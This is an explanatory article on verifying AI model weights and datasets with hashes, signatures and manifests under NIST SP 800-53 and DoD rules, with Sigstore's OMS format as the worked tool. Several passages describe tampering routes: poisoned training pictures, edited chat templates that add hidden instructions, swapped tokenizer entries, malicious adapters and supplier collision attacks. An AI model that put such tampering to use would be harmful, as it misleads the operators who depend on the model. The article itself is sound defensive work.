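# Hashing and signing AI model weights and datasets under NIST integrity and provenance controls

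## Background: hashes, signatures and security authorization

Hashing and digital signing are cryptographic methods for checking that a file is the one its maker released. Software publishers have long used both to protect programs and updates, and AI developers now apply them to trained models and training data. U.S. federal agencies need formal approval before they use a computer system, and to get it they may have to show that they can detect tampering and know where the system's parts came from. These requirements come from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Control SI-7 covers integrity by requiring detection of unauthorized changes, and SR-4 covers provenance, the record of an artifact's origin, ownership, location and changes.

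### Weight files and training datasets

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "truck", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training program sets them by starting from random values, then repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the program saves the weights to disk. A typical image-recognition network with 25 million weights at four bytes each fills 100 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and developers usually split it across many files.

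Weight files are hard to inspect. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program's source code line by line and ask what each change is for, but comparing two weight files yields millions of small numerical differences and hardly any clue to their effect. Changes to the small files distributed with the weights can also alter a model's output. An image-recognition model usually comes with a list of labels, and swapping two lines in that list can make the system report ambulances as trucks without changing the weights. Some weight formats can also carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the file, so a tampered model can compromise the computer as well as the predictions.

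A training dataset for image recognition consists of pictures and the labels that people or other programs have given them, and it may contain millions of files. Some datasets contain only the web addresses where the pictures were when the dataset was compiled. Curators also continue to correct labels and remove items. Naming the dataset used to train a model therefore does little to identify the exact data, unless the developer kept a fixed copy.

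### What a hash shows

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest. If a single bit of the file changes, the new digest looks unrelated to the old one.

Two files can in principle share a digest, since there are far more possible files than digests. The method is secure only if such pairs are too hard to find. An outsider who wants to replace weights that someone else has published must match an existing file *m* by finding a different *m′* with H(*m′*) = H(*m*). For SHA-256, this would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. A dishonest supplier can choose both files freely, preparing a good one and a bad one in advance. This takes only about 2^128 attempts, because the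 number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. Neither attack is feasible against SHA-256, but researchers have produced matching pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so those functions are unsuitable for protecting a model against its own supplier.

A hash protects against an attacker only if the user gets it through a trusted channel. Suppose a download page offers a weight file and lists its SHA-256 digest. If the digest of the downloaded file matches, the user knows the download was not corrupted. But an attacker who controls the page can upload altered weights and list their digest instead, since computing it requires no secret, and the user's check will still pass. To catch this attacker, the user needs the digest from somewhere the attacker cannot write to, such as a contract annex or a second server run by different administrators.

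### What a signature adds

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a file *m*, the signer's software computes the digest H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. A verifier recomputes the digest from *m* and runs a mathematical check that succeeds only if *s* matches both the digest and the public key. Without the private key, there is no known practical way to produce a signature that passes, even for an attacker who has collected many genuine ones.

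In the case of the download page, the attacker can still replace the weights but can no longer produce a valid signature for them. The user still has to obtain an authentic public key, but only once, whereas plain hashes require an authentic digest of every file in every version. If the attacker can pass off a false public key as the signer's, the signature gives no protection, so much of the engineering around signing concerns keys and identities.

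A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed these exact bytes. The signer may have stolen the key, and the file may have been faulty or malicious before it was signed. An outdated release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker may be able to pass it off as the current one unless the verifier also checks the version. Signing does not encrypt the file, so it remains as readable as before.

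### SP 800-53 and the authority to operate

No system has to meet every control in SP 800-53. Each control has a family code and a number. SI-7 is the seventh control in the System and Information Integrity family, and SR-4 is the fourth in the Supply Chain Risk Management family. Many controls also have enhancements, numbered in parentheses, that an organization may select in addition to the base control. SI-7(6), for example, adds cryptographic protection. Some controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often a check has to run.

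To choose controls, an agency first rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, each as low, moderate or high. For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides a default set of controls, called a baseline, for each level, and a separate privacy baseline that applies at every level. The agency then tailors the baseline to its own system. An overlay is tailoring that somebody else has already done for a particular kind of system. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes it as a set of controls, enhancements and supporting information, such as values for the blanks in the controls. Its makers may derive it from a baseline or put it together independently.

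Once the controls are in place, an assessor tests them and writes up the findings. These findings, the security plan and a list of unresolved weaknesses (the plan of action and milestones) form the core of the authorization package, which goes to an authorizing official. If the official formally accepts the remaining risk, the system receives an authority to operate (ATO), sometimes with conditions. The system may not go into service without an ATO. *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, which the Pentagon technical support office CTTSO wrote for its development projects, traces the duty to assess and authorize systems before operational use to both federal law and department policy. The official weighs the whole package, so a system may be authorized despite a missing digital signature, but a complete set of hashes will not make up for poor evidence elsewhere.

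National security systems follow separate rules. They include weapons systems, systems that directly serve military or intelligence missions, and systems that handle classified information. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets their minimum requirements. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually cited as CNSSI 1253, covers how to rate a system and choose its controls. The controls come from the SP 800-53 catalogue, but CNSSI 1253 keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of using the highest as the overall rating. For example, a system can rate low for confidentiality because the pictures it processes are unclassified, and high for integrity because its errors could send a patrol to the wrong place.

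All organizations in the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, must select controls from CNSSI 1253 whether or not a system counts as a national security system, according to an October 2023 memorandum cited in the department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025).

### An invented example

A hypothetical case, in which every step is routine, shows where hashes and signatures apply. A contractor downloads image-recognition weights openly released by a research group. It fine-tunes them by continuing their training on a smaller set of vehicle pictures that it has collected from several sources. It then compresses the model by storing each weight in one byte instead of four, so that the model runs on modest hardware. Finally, it delivers the files to a military ground station, where operators use the model to find vehicles in incoming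 imagery.

The contractor can check the download against the research group's signature, but the ground station cannot use that signature directly. Fine-tuning alters nearly all the weights and compression rewrites the whole file, so the delivered model's digest does not match the original's. The ground station can instead check the contractor's own signature on the files that arrived. To learn whether the model descends from the research group's release, it also needs a record that links the digests by listing which weights and pictures went in, what the contractor did to them, and which file came out. SI-7 covers the check on arrival, and SR-4 covers the record of descent. Neither would reveal that one of the contractor's picture sources was hostile and had planted examples that teach the model to overlook a certain vehicle.

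### NIST's unfinished AI overlays

SP 800-53 already applies to AI systems, as it does to any other software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies this on the grounds that the security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers it runs on, and that many organizations already have staff and procedures for these controls. The catalogue lacks advice on how to apply a control written for programs and firmware to a file of weights. NIST set out to provide that advice in August 2025 with a concept paper for a series of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

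According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project was renamed COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Earlier documents keep the old wording. The change invites confusion because SI already stands for System and Information Integrity in the control catalogue, as in SI-7.

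The project has five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST lists training data and model weights among the components to protect. The ground station's model belongs under predictive AI, which in NIST's description includes classification services. Predictive AI also has the most text so far, an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. The outline covers eleven controls. Under baseline configuration (CM-2), for example, NIST advises organizations to include models, data pipelines and model configuration files in the configuration they record and manage.

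The integrity and provenance controls SI-7, SI-7(5) (automated responses to integrity violations), SR-4, and SR-11 (component authenticity) appear only in a list of further candidates, with no tailoring text. The outline also assumes that the system has a moderate impact level and already meets the moderate baseline, and NIST asked for comment on that assumption. A ground station with a high integrity rating would start from a different baseline.

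NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes, NISTIR 8605 on method and NISTIR 8605A on predictive AI, by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. At the end of May 2026, the publication list of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained only a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and neither draft had appeared by early December. The overlay team planned to match the attacks in the taxonomy's 2025 edition with controls, but on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy that concentrates on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

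Even the finished overlays will be voluntary. NIST offers them as a starting point, and organizations can adopt as much or as little of them as they like. The one recent change to SI-7 itself applies to more than AI. According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2025), Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, final since 27 August 2025, revised the enhancement SI-7(12) on integrity verification but did not change the baselines. NIST presents the release as an update on how organizations develop, test and deploy software.

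### What the Defense Department advises

DoD has gone further than NIST, at least in naming controls. The first version of its tailoring guide dates from July 2024. The second, dated 14 July 2025, added lists of controls to consider when assessing AI models. The guide covers every AI system operated by DoD or by a contractor on its behalf, but it is guidance, and those responsible for each system decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible.

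The guide divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer (the computers, storage and networks) and the model that runs on it. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO. The model goes through a shorter procedure, Assess Only, and the resulting evidence becomes part of the host system's authorization package. For the invented contractor, the ground station's authorizing official will see a file on the model with its source, training background, scan results, security test results and software bill of materials (an inventory of components). When the contractor later delivers a new version, the station typically will not need a new authorization, but the official can require one and should do so if the risk has changed.

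The text covers integrity briefly. It says that algorithms and data need assessment against controls such as "software and model integrity checks", with SI-7 as the example, and warns that weak assessment may let in backdoors. The lists of controls give the detail and mark each control as a priority for the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The SR-4 entries below come from the list for design and acquisition, and the SI-7 entries come from the list for development.

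| Control | Subject | Infrastructure layer | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4 | Provenance | | yes |
| SR-4(3) | Validate as genuine and not altered | | yes |
| SI-7 | Software, firmware and information integrity | yes | yes |
| SI-7(1) | Integrity checks | | yes |
| SI-7(2) | Automated notifications of violations | yes | yes |
| SI-7(3) | Centrally managed integrity tools | yes | yes |
| SI-7(5) | Automated response to violations | | yes |
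| SI-7(6) | Cryptographic protection | yes | |
| SI-7(8) | Auditing of significant events | | yes |
| SI-7(12) | Integrity verification | yes | |
| SI-7(15) | Code authentication | | yes |

The guide marks cryptographic protection, the enhancement most obviously related to hashing and signing, for the infrastructure but not the model, and marks code authentication for the model but not the infrastructure. It does not explain this odd split. Its list for systems in operation omits both SI-7 and SR-4, although a ground station may reload its weights many times over the years and each reload is an opportunity to notice a change. These gaps support few conclusions, because DoD calls the lists a reasonable starting point and not a complete analysis, and the host system's controls from CNSSI 1253 apply in any case. The guide also specifies no hash function, signature format or manifest for contractors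 to deliver, and says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on which criteria suffice.

DoD wants more systems to move to continuous authorization, in which ongoing monitoring replaces much of the periodic review, but it had not yet set criteria for AI systems when it published the guide's second version. KDM Analytics' *Blade RiskManager* (2025), a vendor's white paper, describes a newer DoD framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, that also moves toward continuous authorization, with more automation. Hashes and signatures suit this approach fairly well because a machine can recheck them at any time without a human assessor.

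### The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act

Congress has since ordered the department to write binding rules. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, has two sections relevant to model integrity.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Department of Defense acquires, covering data poisoning in the supply chain and adversarial tampering, among other risks. Its definition of AI includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", the data used in development and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. The tailoring guide, by contrast, mentions weights by name only in a passage on disposal. The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible and extend the department's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification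 for contractors. Requirements are to become stricter as the potential harm from theft or tampering increases, and the strictest tier, for the most capable systems, should come close to the protection of national security systems.

The other provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), calls for a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which an attacker hides program code in a saved model file. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI systems against corruption and unauthorized manipulation. The policy was due within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and a report on the department's existing practices was due by 31 August.

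Neither section mentions hashes, signatures, SI-7 or SR-4, so the department must choose the method. The contractor in the example would be a covered entity under section 1513, because it develops AI under an agreement with the department. To impose the contractor's new duties, the act directs the Secretary of Defense to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for defense contracts, "or take other similar action".

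## How a set of weight files is hashed

A hash of one file doesn't detect changes to the other files in a model's directory. Signing software therefore builds a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash and represents the whole model. Sigstore, a project that also runs a public signing service, provides a widely used open-source library for this called model-signing. Sigstore's *model_signing* describes version 1.1.1 of the library, which hashes the files to produce the manifest that the signer then signs.

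### From a directory to a manifest

The software starts by listing the files in the model's directory. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it skips files that belong to Git, the version-control system that many developers use to download models, and users can exclude others, such as a README. If it finds a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, it stops with an error unless the user has allowed links. This error can surprise users because the download tool of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, often fills a model's directory with links to files in a common store.

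The manifest lists each file by its path relative to the model's directory, so `config.json` has the same name whether it is in the contractor's `/home/build/model/` or the ground station's `D:\models\vehicles\`. The entries also need a fixed order, usually alphabetical, because operating systems list directories in different orders. Without these rules, two people with identical files could produce different manifests.

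The software then hashes each file and may combine the results into one value. If the digests in order are *h₁* to *hₙ*, a simple combination is

R = H(*h₁* ‖ *h₂* ‖ … ‖ *hₙ*)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. R is a root hash, and with SHA-256 it takes up 32 bytes however large the model is. For an early version of the library, Maruseac, in *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes*, used a value of this kind to identify the model and listed the individual hashes alongside it for the verifier to check. A root hash is also useful in other documents. A proposal on the project's discussion page by the user ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, uses it to tie test results, component inventories and build records to the same model.

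The formula above covers the contents and order of the files but not their names. Suppose an attacker renames `labels.txt` to `labels_old.txt`, and the program falls back on a built-in list of labels when it cannot find the file. R stays the same if the alphabetical order of the files does not change. The signer must therefore sign the names too, either by including them in the input to R or by putting them in a signed list.

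Verifiers can make a similar mistake. *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, another early change to the library, warns about verifiers that only look up each file's hash in the signed list. They can miss files that have been renamed, deleted, or swapped with each other. If the ground station had one weight file for its daylight camera and another for its infrared camera, an attacker could swap their names and both hashes would still be on the list. A sound check compares the complete set of signed paths and hashes with the files on disk.

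Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, added in version 1.1.0, to ignore files that are in the directory but missing from the manifest. This is convenient when someone has added notes to a model, but it also lets through any program file an attacker has planted for the loading software to pick up.

Finally, the manifest has to become a fixed sequence of bytes, because a signature covers bytes and the same list can be written with different spacing or field order. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends converting the manifest to a canonical form, meaning a single agreed way of writing it, before signing.

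### Which attacks the hash has to withstand

NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen hash value, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

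An outsider who wants to replace published weights has to defeat the hash function's second-preimage resistance, but a dishonest supplier can prepare a good file and a bad one together, and so only has to defeat its collision resistance. A supplier who managed this could submit the good file for evaluation and ship the bad one, which would match both the digest in the evaluation report and the supplier's signature.

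Weight files give such a supplier plenty of data to adjust. Collision attacks typically need stretches of random-looking data that the attacker can change freely, and the low-order digits of billions of weights barely affect the output. The attack on SHA-1 is practical. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, according to the news list in NIST's *Hash Functions*. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, a post to a mailing list for the OpenSSL cryptographic library, Bonner (2026) gives the general rule that a hash computed before signing should be collision resistant. The rule fits model deliveries well because a military buyer can seldom rule out a hostile or compromised supplier.

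Preimage resistance lets an agency publish the digest of a secret weight file without revealing the weights. The protection is weaker for a short, predictable file, such as a configuration file with a few settings, because an outsider can hash guesses until a hash matches the digest.

Second-preimage strength falls slightly as file size grows. For SHA-256, NIST gives it as 256 − L bits, where L = log₂(file length in bits / 512). A 140 GB file has 1.12 × 10¹² bits, so L is about 31 and the strength is about 225 bits. An attack would take around 2²²⁵ attempts, which is still far out of reach. Collision strength stays at 128 bits for files of any length.

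### Whole files, shards and trees

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, so only one processor core can work on a given file at a time. If a model is split into many files, several cores can hash them in parallel, but the job takes at least as long as hashing the largest file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face recommended pieces of around 20 GB and set a limit of 50 GB per file.

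A verifier can hash a model without loading all of it into memory, although Red Hat lists having to do so as a drawback of using a single signature for a whole model. The Sigstore library reads 1 MB at a time by default and keeps only a small running state between reads.

To put more cores to work, the software can cut each file into shards of fixed size and hash them separately. Each entry in the manifest then needs the shard's position in the file as well as the path. Whole-file hashing is the library's default, and when a user chooses shards, the default size is 1 GB. (Hugging Face users also apply the word "shard" to the separate files of a large model, which is a different kind of division.)

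Smaller shards make the manifest longer. The library's default shard size used to be about 1 MB, which would give a 140 GB model some 140,000 entries and 4.5 MB of digests, excluding paths. The project raised the default to 1 GB in February 2025. Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, reported that the change made hashing 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model, and shrank the manifest by 99.9%. Shards of 50 MiB already gave most of the speed gain, so the main benefit of going up to 1 GB was a shorter manifest.

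A Merkle tree joins neighbouring shard digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the new digests until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any shard changes every digest on the path from that shard to the root. To prove that a shard belongs to the model, a sender supplies the shard and the neighbouring digest at each level, and the receiver recomputes the path. Well-designed trees put one tag before file data and another before pairs of digests, so an attacker cannot present a pair of digests as file data.

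The table compares the methods for a 140 GB model stored as 28 files of 5 GB each. It assumes SHA-256 and leaves out the space for paths.

| Method | Digests to publish | Cores that can work at once | Needed to check one 1 GB piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 28 (896 bytes) | 28 | the 5 GB file that contains it |
| 1 GB shards | 140 (4,480 bytes) | 140 | the piece itself |
| Merkle tree over 1 GB shards | 1 root (32 bytes) | 140 | the piece and up to 8 digests |

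A flat list of shard digests is enough for most models, since a few kilobytes of digests are negligible beside 140 GB of weights. Hash trees are more useful when there are millions of pieces, or when a device receives a model in parts and must check each part as it arrives.

CoSAI recommends a single hash over all the files of a small model, one hash per file for moderate and large models, and hashes of file portions for extremely large ones. Hashing files separately lets users check only the files they need, for example when a site offers the same model in several formats.

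All these methods give different values for the same bytes. The SHA-256 digest on a download page normally covers a whole file, so it will not match anything in a sharded manifest of that file. A verifier has to repeat the signer's method exactly. The Sigstore library can detect the necessary settings from the signature.

### How long hashing takes

For a 140 GB model, such as one with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, one core that hashes 1 GB per second needs 140 seconds. With shards, the time is roughly

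T = S / min(*p* × *h*, *d*)

where S is the size of the model, *p* the number of cores, *h* the hashing speed of one core and *d* the speed at which the disk delivers data. If the disk reads 7 GB per second, seven cores bring the time down to 20 seconds, and an eighth makes no difference. If the disk manages only 0.5 GB per second, hashing takes 280 seconds with any number of cores.

Sigstore published timings for an early version of its library, based on a single run. The largest model tested was Falcon-7B, at 14 GB. The tests used two machines, one with 48 virtual processors and 200 GB of memory and the other with 2 virtual processors and 4 GB.

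| Method | Signing, 48 processors | Verifying, 48 processors | Signing, 2 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree representation of the directory | 12.2 s | 11.8 s | about 2 min |
| List of 1 GB shards, hashed in parallel | 2.1 s | 1.8 s | about 2 min |

The gap on the large machine probably comes from the parallel work, so it is not evidence against tree hashing itself. The small machine processed only about 0.11 GB per second with either method. Two cores can normally hash much faster than that, which suggests that the disk limited the speed.

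Signing an 8 KB model took about a second on both machines, so roughly one second of each result is fixed overhead. Allowing for that, a model ten times the size of Falcon-7B would take the large machine nearly two minutes with the first method and about 11 seconds with parallel shards. The small machine would need about 20 minutes. The 11-second estimate assumes that data arrives at more than 12 GB per second. The large machine had enough memory to hold all of Falcon-7B, so it may not have read the files from disk during the test, and a first read of 140 GB could well be slower.

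These times are acceptable for deliveries a few times a year, but they matter more when an operator checks the weights at every load. Red Hat mentions hashing on graphics processors as a possible future improvement, but that would not help a system limited by disk speed.

### Algorithms for federal systems

Two Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) specify the hash functions that NIST approves for protecting sensitive but unclassified federal information. FIPS 180-4 contains SHA-1 and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512. FIPS 202 contains the SHA-3 family. NIST (2022) allows agencies to use SHA-2 and the four fixed-length SHA-3 functions wherever they need a secure hash, and encourages designers to support at least SHA-256 so that products can work together.

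NIST told agencies years ago to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures and now wants them to stop using it for everything as soon as possible. After 2030, cryptographic modules that still include SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will lose their current validation status. The next version of FIPS 180-4 will omit it, according to NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023). This affects model users because Git has traditionally identified versions by SHA-1 hashes. A Git version number is a useful record of which release the contractor downloaded, but a SHA-256 manifest is better evidence that the files are the same.

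The Sigstore library uses SHA-256 by default and also offers BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. BLAKE3 is attractive for its speed. Its internal tree lets it hash one file on many cores, so the library skips its own sharding when a user selects it. However, neither FIPS 180-4 nor FIPS 202 includes BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, so an assessor of a federal system may refuse to count a BLAKE3 manifest as cryptographic protection, even if the function has no known flaw.

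The contractor can get most of the same speed by using SHA-256 with shards. If a supplier's manifest uses BLAKE3, the contractor can check the files against it on arrival and then compute a SHA-256 manifest of the same files for its own records. The security plan should state that the first check still relies on BLAKE3, an unapproved function. NIST specifies its own parallel hash function, ParallelHash, in Special Publication 800-185, but the library does not offer it.

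NIST approves algorithms such as SHA-256 but runs a separate program to validate their implementations, and federal systems generally have to use validated cryptographic modules. A Python program often uses the SHA-256 implementation in whatever cryptographic library is installed on the computer, so the same signing tool may meet the requirement on one machine and fail it on another.

National security systems face a stricter rule, the National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms, called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). According to a developer's comment in Mozilla's *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, it requires SHA digests of at least 384 or 512 bits. SHA-256 is too short for that, and version 1.1.1 of the Sigstore library offers neither SHA-384 nor SHA-512. If the ground station is a national security system, the contractor should settle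 the required digest length with the customer before choosing a signing tool.

### Files to hash besides the weights

The manifest also has to cover the smaller files that affect a model's output. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit. Red Hat's reason for treating them together is that if a publisher signs each file separately, users can combine files from different releases and every signature will still be valid.

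The configuration specifies how the software builds the network and prepares its input. For the ground station's model, it might include the image size and the scale for pixel brightness. An attacker who changes the brightness scale can make the model miss vehicles at dusk without changing the weight file's digest.

Language models have more such files, including those that define the tokenizer and the chat template. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and assigns each piece a number, and the network receives only the numbers. Swapping the numbers assigned to "friendly" and "hostile" would reverse the meaning of a report before the model processed it. A chat template is a short script that combines the user's messages and any standing instructions into a single text for the model. Someone who can edit the template can add an instruction to every conversation, and users may never see it. Some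 releases keep the template in a separate file and others put it in the tokenizer's configuration, so hashing the whole directory is safest.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original file. In the common LoRA method, the software replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix W contains about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A small download can therefore adapt the model to a new task or to an attacker's purpose. Adapters often come from a different publisher and sit in a different directory, so a manifest of the base model usually omits them.

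Custom code deserves the most care because it can do anything the user's account can do. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual network design, and the loading software runs them if the user permits it. The configuration may also point to code in another online repository. A manifest of the local directory then covers the pointer but not the code, which its owner can change at any time. The contractor can solve this by copying the code into the model's directory and editing the configuration to use the copy before hashing the directory.

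### Bytes and behaviour

A digest identifies an exact sequence of bytes but does not measure how similar two models are. Changing one bit of a file changes about 128 of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 digest, which is about as many as differ between the digests of two unrelated files.

Many harmless operations change the digest. Converting weights from one file format to another can preserve every number but rearrange the bytes. Saving a model again with a newer version of the software may add a version number or reorder the layers. Quantization, the compression step in the contractor's work, changes the numbers. If the available levels are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.7312 becomes the integer 73, which the software later reads as 0.73. The compressed model has a new digest but may still classify nearly every picture as before.

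A harmful edit can be much smaller. Google (2025) lists slight changes to the weights, hidden changes to the architecture, and malicious code in the saved file among the ways to compromise a model. A mismatch looks the same in all these cases, so the operator has to treat it as unexplained until somebody finds the cause.

CoSAI says the producer of a quantized or fine-tuned model should sign each new version, preferably as soon as it exists. The contractor would sign both the fine-tuned model and the compressed one, and record how it made the second from the first. The customer can test that record by repeating the compression. If the contractor has supplied the software version and all the settings, and the process involves no randomness, the result should match the delivered file bit for bit.

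After a plain format conversion, the customer can check the weights more directly by loading both files, putting the numbers in a standard order and representation, and comparing or hashing each layer's weights separately. Sigstore mentions hashing individual tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) as a possible future feature, though mainly to speed up work on very large models. These hashes could stay the same when the file format changes if the software fixed the representation of the numbers. Quantization would still change them because it replaces the numbers with approximations.

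## The OpenSSF Model Signing format and its use

Once the software has built a manifest, the model's producer has to sign it and deliver the signature in a form that the recipient's software can read. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for this, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security. The Sigstore library is the reference implementation of OMS.

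Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing library in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* on 4 April 2025, after about a year of work by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The specification of the format followed on 25 June. Version 1.1.1 of the library is dated 10 October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025), and the project's documentation still described that version in June 2026.

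The library's maturity is unclear. In its release notes, Sigstore promises a stable, backwards-compatible interface from version 1.0 on, but the package listing for 1.1.1 is still labelled "Alpha". Red Hat distributes its own build, which is listed as a technology preview on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 1.0.1 had to restore support for signatures in an experimental 0.2 format because production systems were using them. A ground station may keep a model for many years, so the contractor would do well to archive the verification software with each delivery.

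### Three nested layers

An OMS signature is a single JSON file (a text file of named fields), which the library names `model.sig` by default. It is stored beside the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI considered storing the signature inside the model file, but each weight format would then need its own modification.

The innermost layer is an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software. Each statement has a subject (the thing the claim is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). In OMS, the subject is the model's root hash, and the predicate lists the files with their hashes and the settings the signer used for hashing.

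Around the statement goes a DSSE envelope, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It holds the statement, a label for the statement's type, and the signature. The signer does not sign the statement alone. If *t* is the type label and *b* the bytes of the statement, the signature covers

PAE(*t*, *b*) = "DSSEv1" ‖ len(*t*) ‖ *t* ‖ len(*b*) ‖ *b*

with a space between the parts. Because the type is under the signature, an attacker cannot take validly signed bytes and pass them off as another kind of document. The two lengths fix where each part ends. The envelope also stores the exact bytes that the signer signed, so the verifier can check them as they are and does not have to reproduce the signer's spacing or field order.

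The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed for verification. According to Red Hat, this is the public key or a chain of certificates for traditional signing, while signing through Sigstore's service adds a certificate and details of a public log entry. The library produces a bundle in every case, even for a contractor who never contacts that service. Since version 1.1.0, the library can match a key by its hash, and it warns about older bundles that contain the raw key.

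Other supply-chain tools use the same inner layers. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software builds, recommends DSSE for the envelope and in-toto for the statement, and lets the predicate vary with the purpose. Software that already reads signed build records can therefore open an OMS envelope, though it needs extra code to compare the listed hashes with a model on disk.

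### A manifest for the ground station's model

Suppose the contractor delivers a directory called `vehicles` with three files: the compressed weights, a configuration file and the list of labels. The statement might look like this, with shortened digests and type labels:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "vehicles", "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e…" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
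  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github",
                       ".gitignore", "cache"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a40b…" },
      { "name": "labels.txt",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "19f3…" },
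      { "name": "weights.safetensors",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e852…" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The digest beginning 7c1e is the root hash, computed from the three file digests below it. The `serialization` part specifies that the verifier must hash whole files with SHA-256 and skip the listed paths. The contractor added `cache` to that list because the program that runs the model writes temporary files there that differ between machines.

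The project's descriptions of the format conflict, so anyone writing a parser should check it against a real signature file. The README for version 1.1.1 puts the paths and digests in the subject. The Sigstore documentation for the same version puts them in the predicate, as in the example, and ralphbean likewise describes the subject as the root hash.

### Signing and verifying

The signing code in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* hashes the model to get a manifest, turns the manifest into a statement, signs the statement, and writes the resulting bundle to disk. By default it signs through Sigstore's service, which asks the user to log in. The contractor can instead supply a private key, a certificate, or a key stored in a hardware device. The hashing settings are the same for all these methods.

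At the ground station, the verification software first checks the signature in the envelope against the public key or identity that the station expects from the contractor. If this succeeds, the list of files is authentic. The software then hashes the files on disk with the recorded settings and compares the result with the list. The model passes only if both checks succeed.

Neither check is enough alone. If someone alters the weights but leaves the contractor's genuine `model.sig` beside them, the signature will still be valid because it covers the list, which has not changed. Only the second check exposes the alteration. The signature check guards against an attacker who also rewrites the list.

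Red Hat demonstrates the second check on a small IBM language model, Granite 3.2 2B. After signing the model and verifying it successfully, Red Hat deletes `config.json` and runs the verification again, which fails with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is misleading because the signature was still valid, but the directory no longer matched the list. Version 1.1.0 added details on the cause, which can keep an operator from investigating a stolen key when a file has only been deleted.

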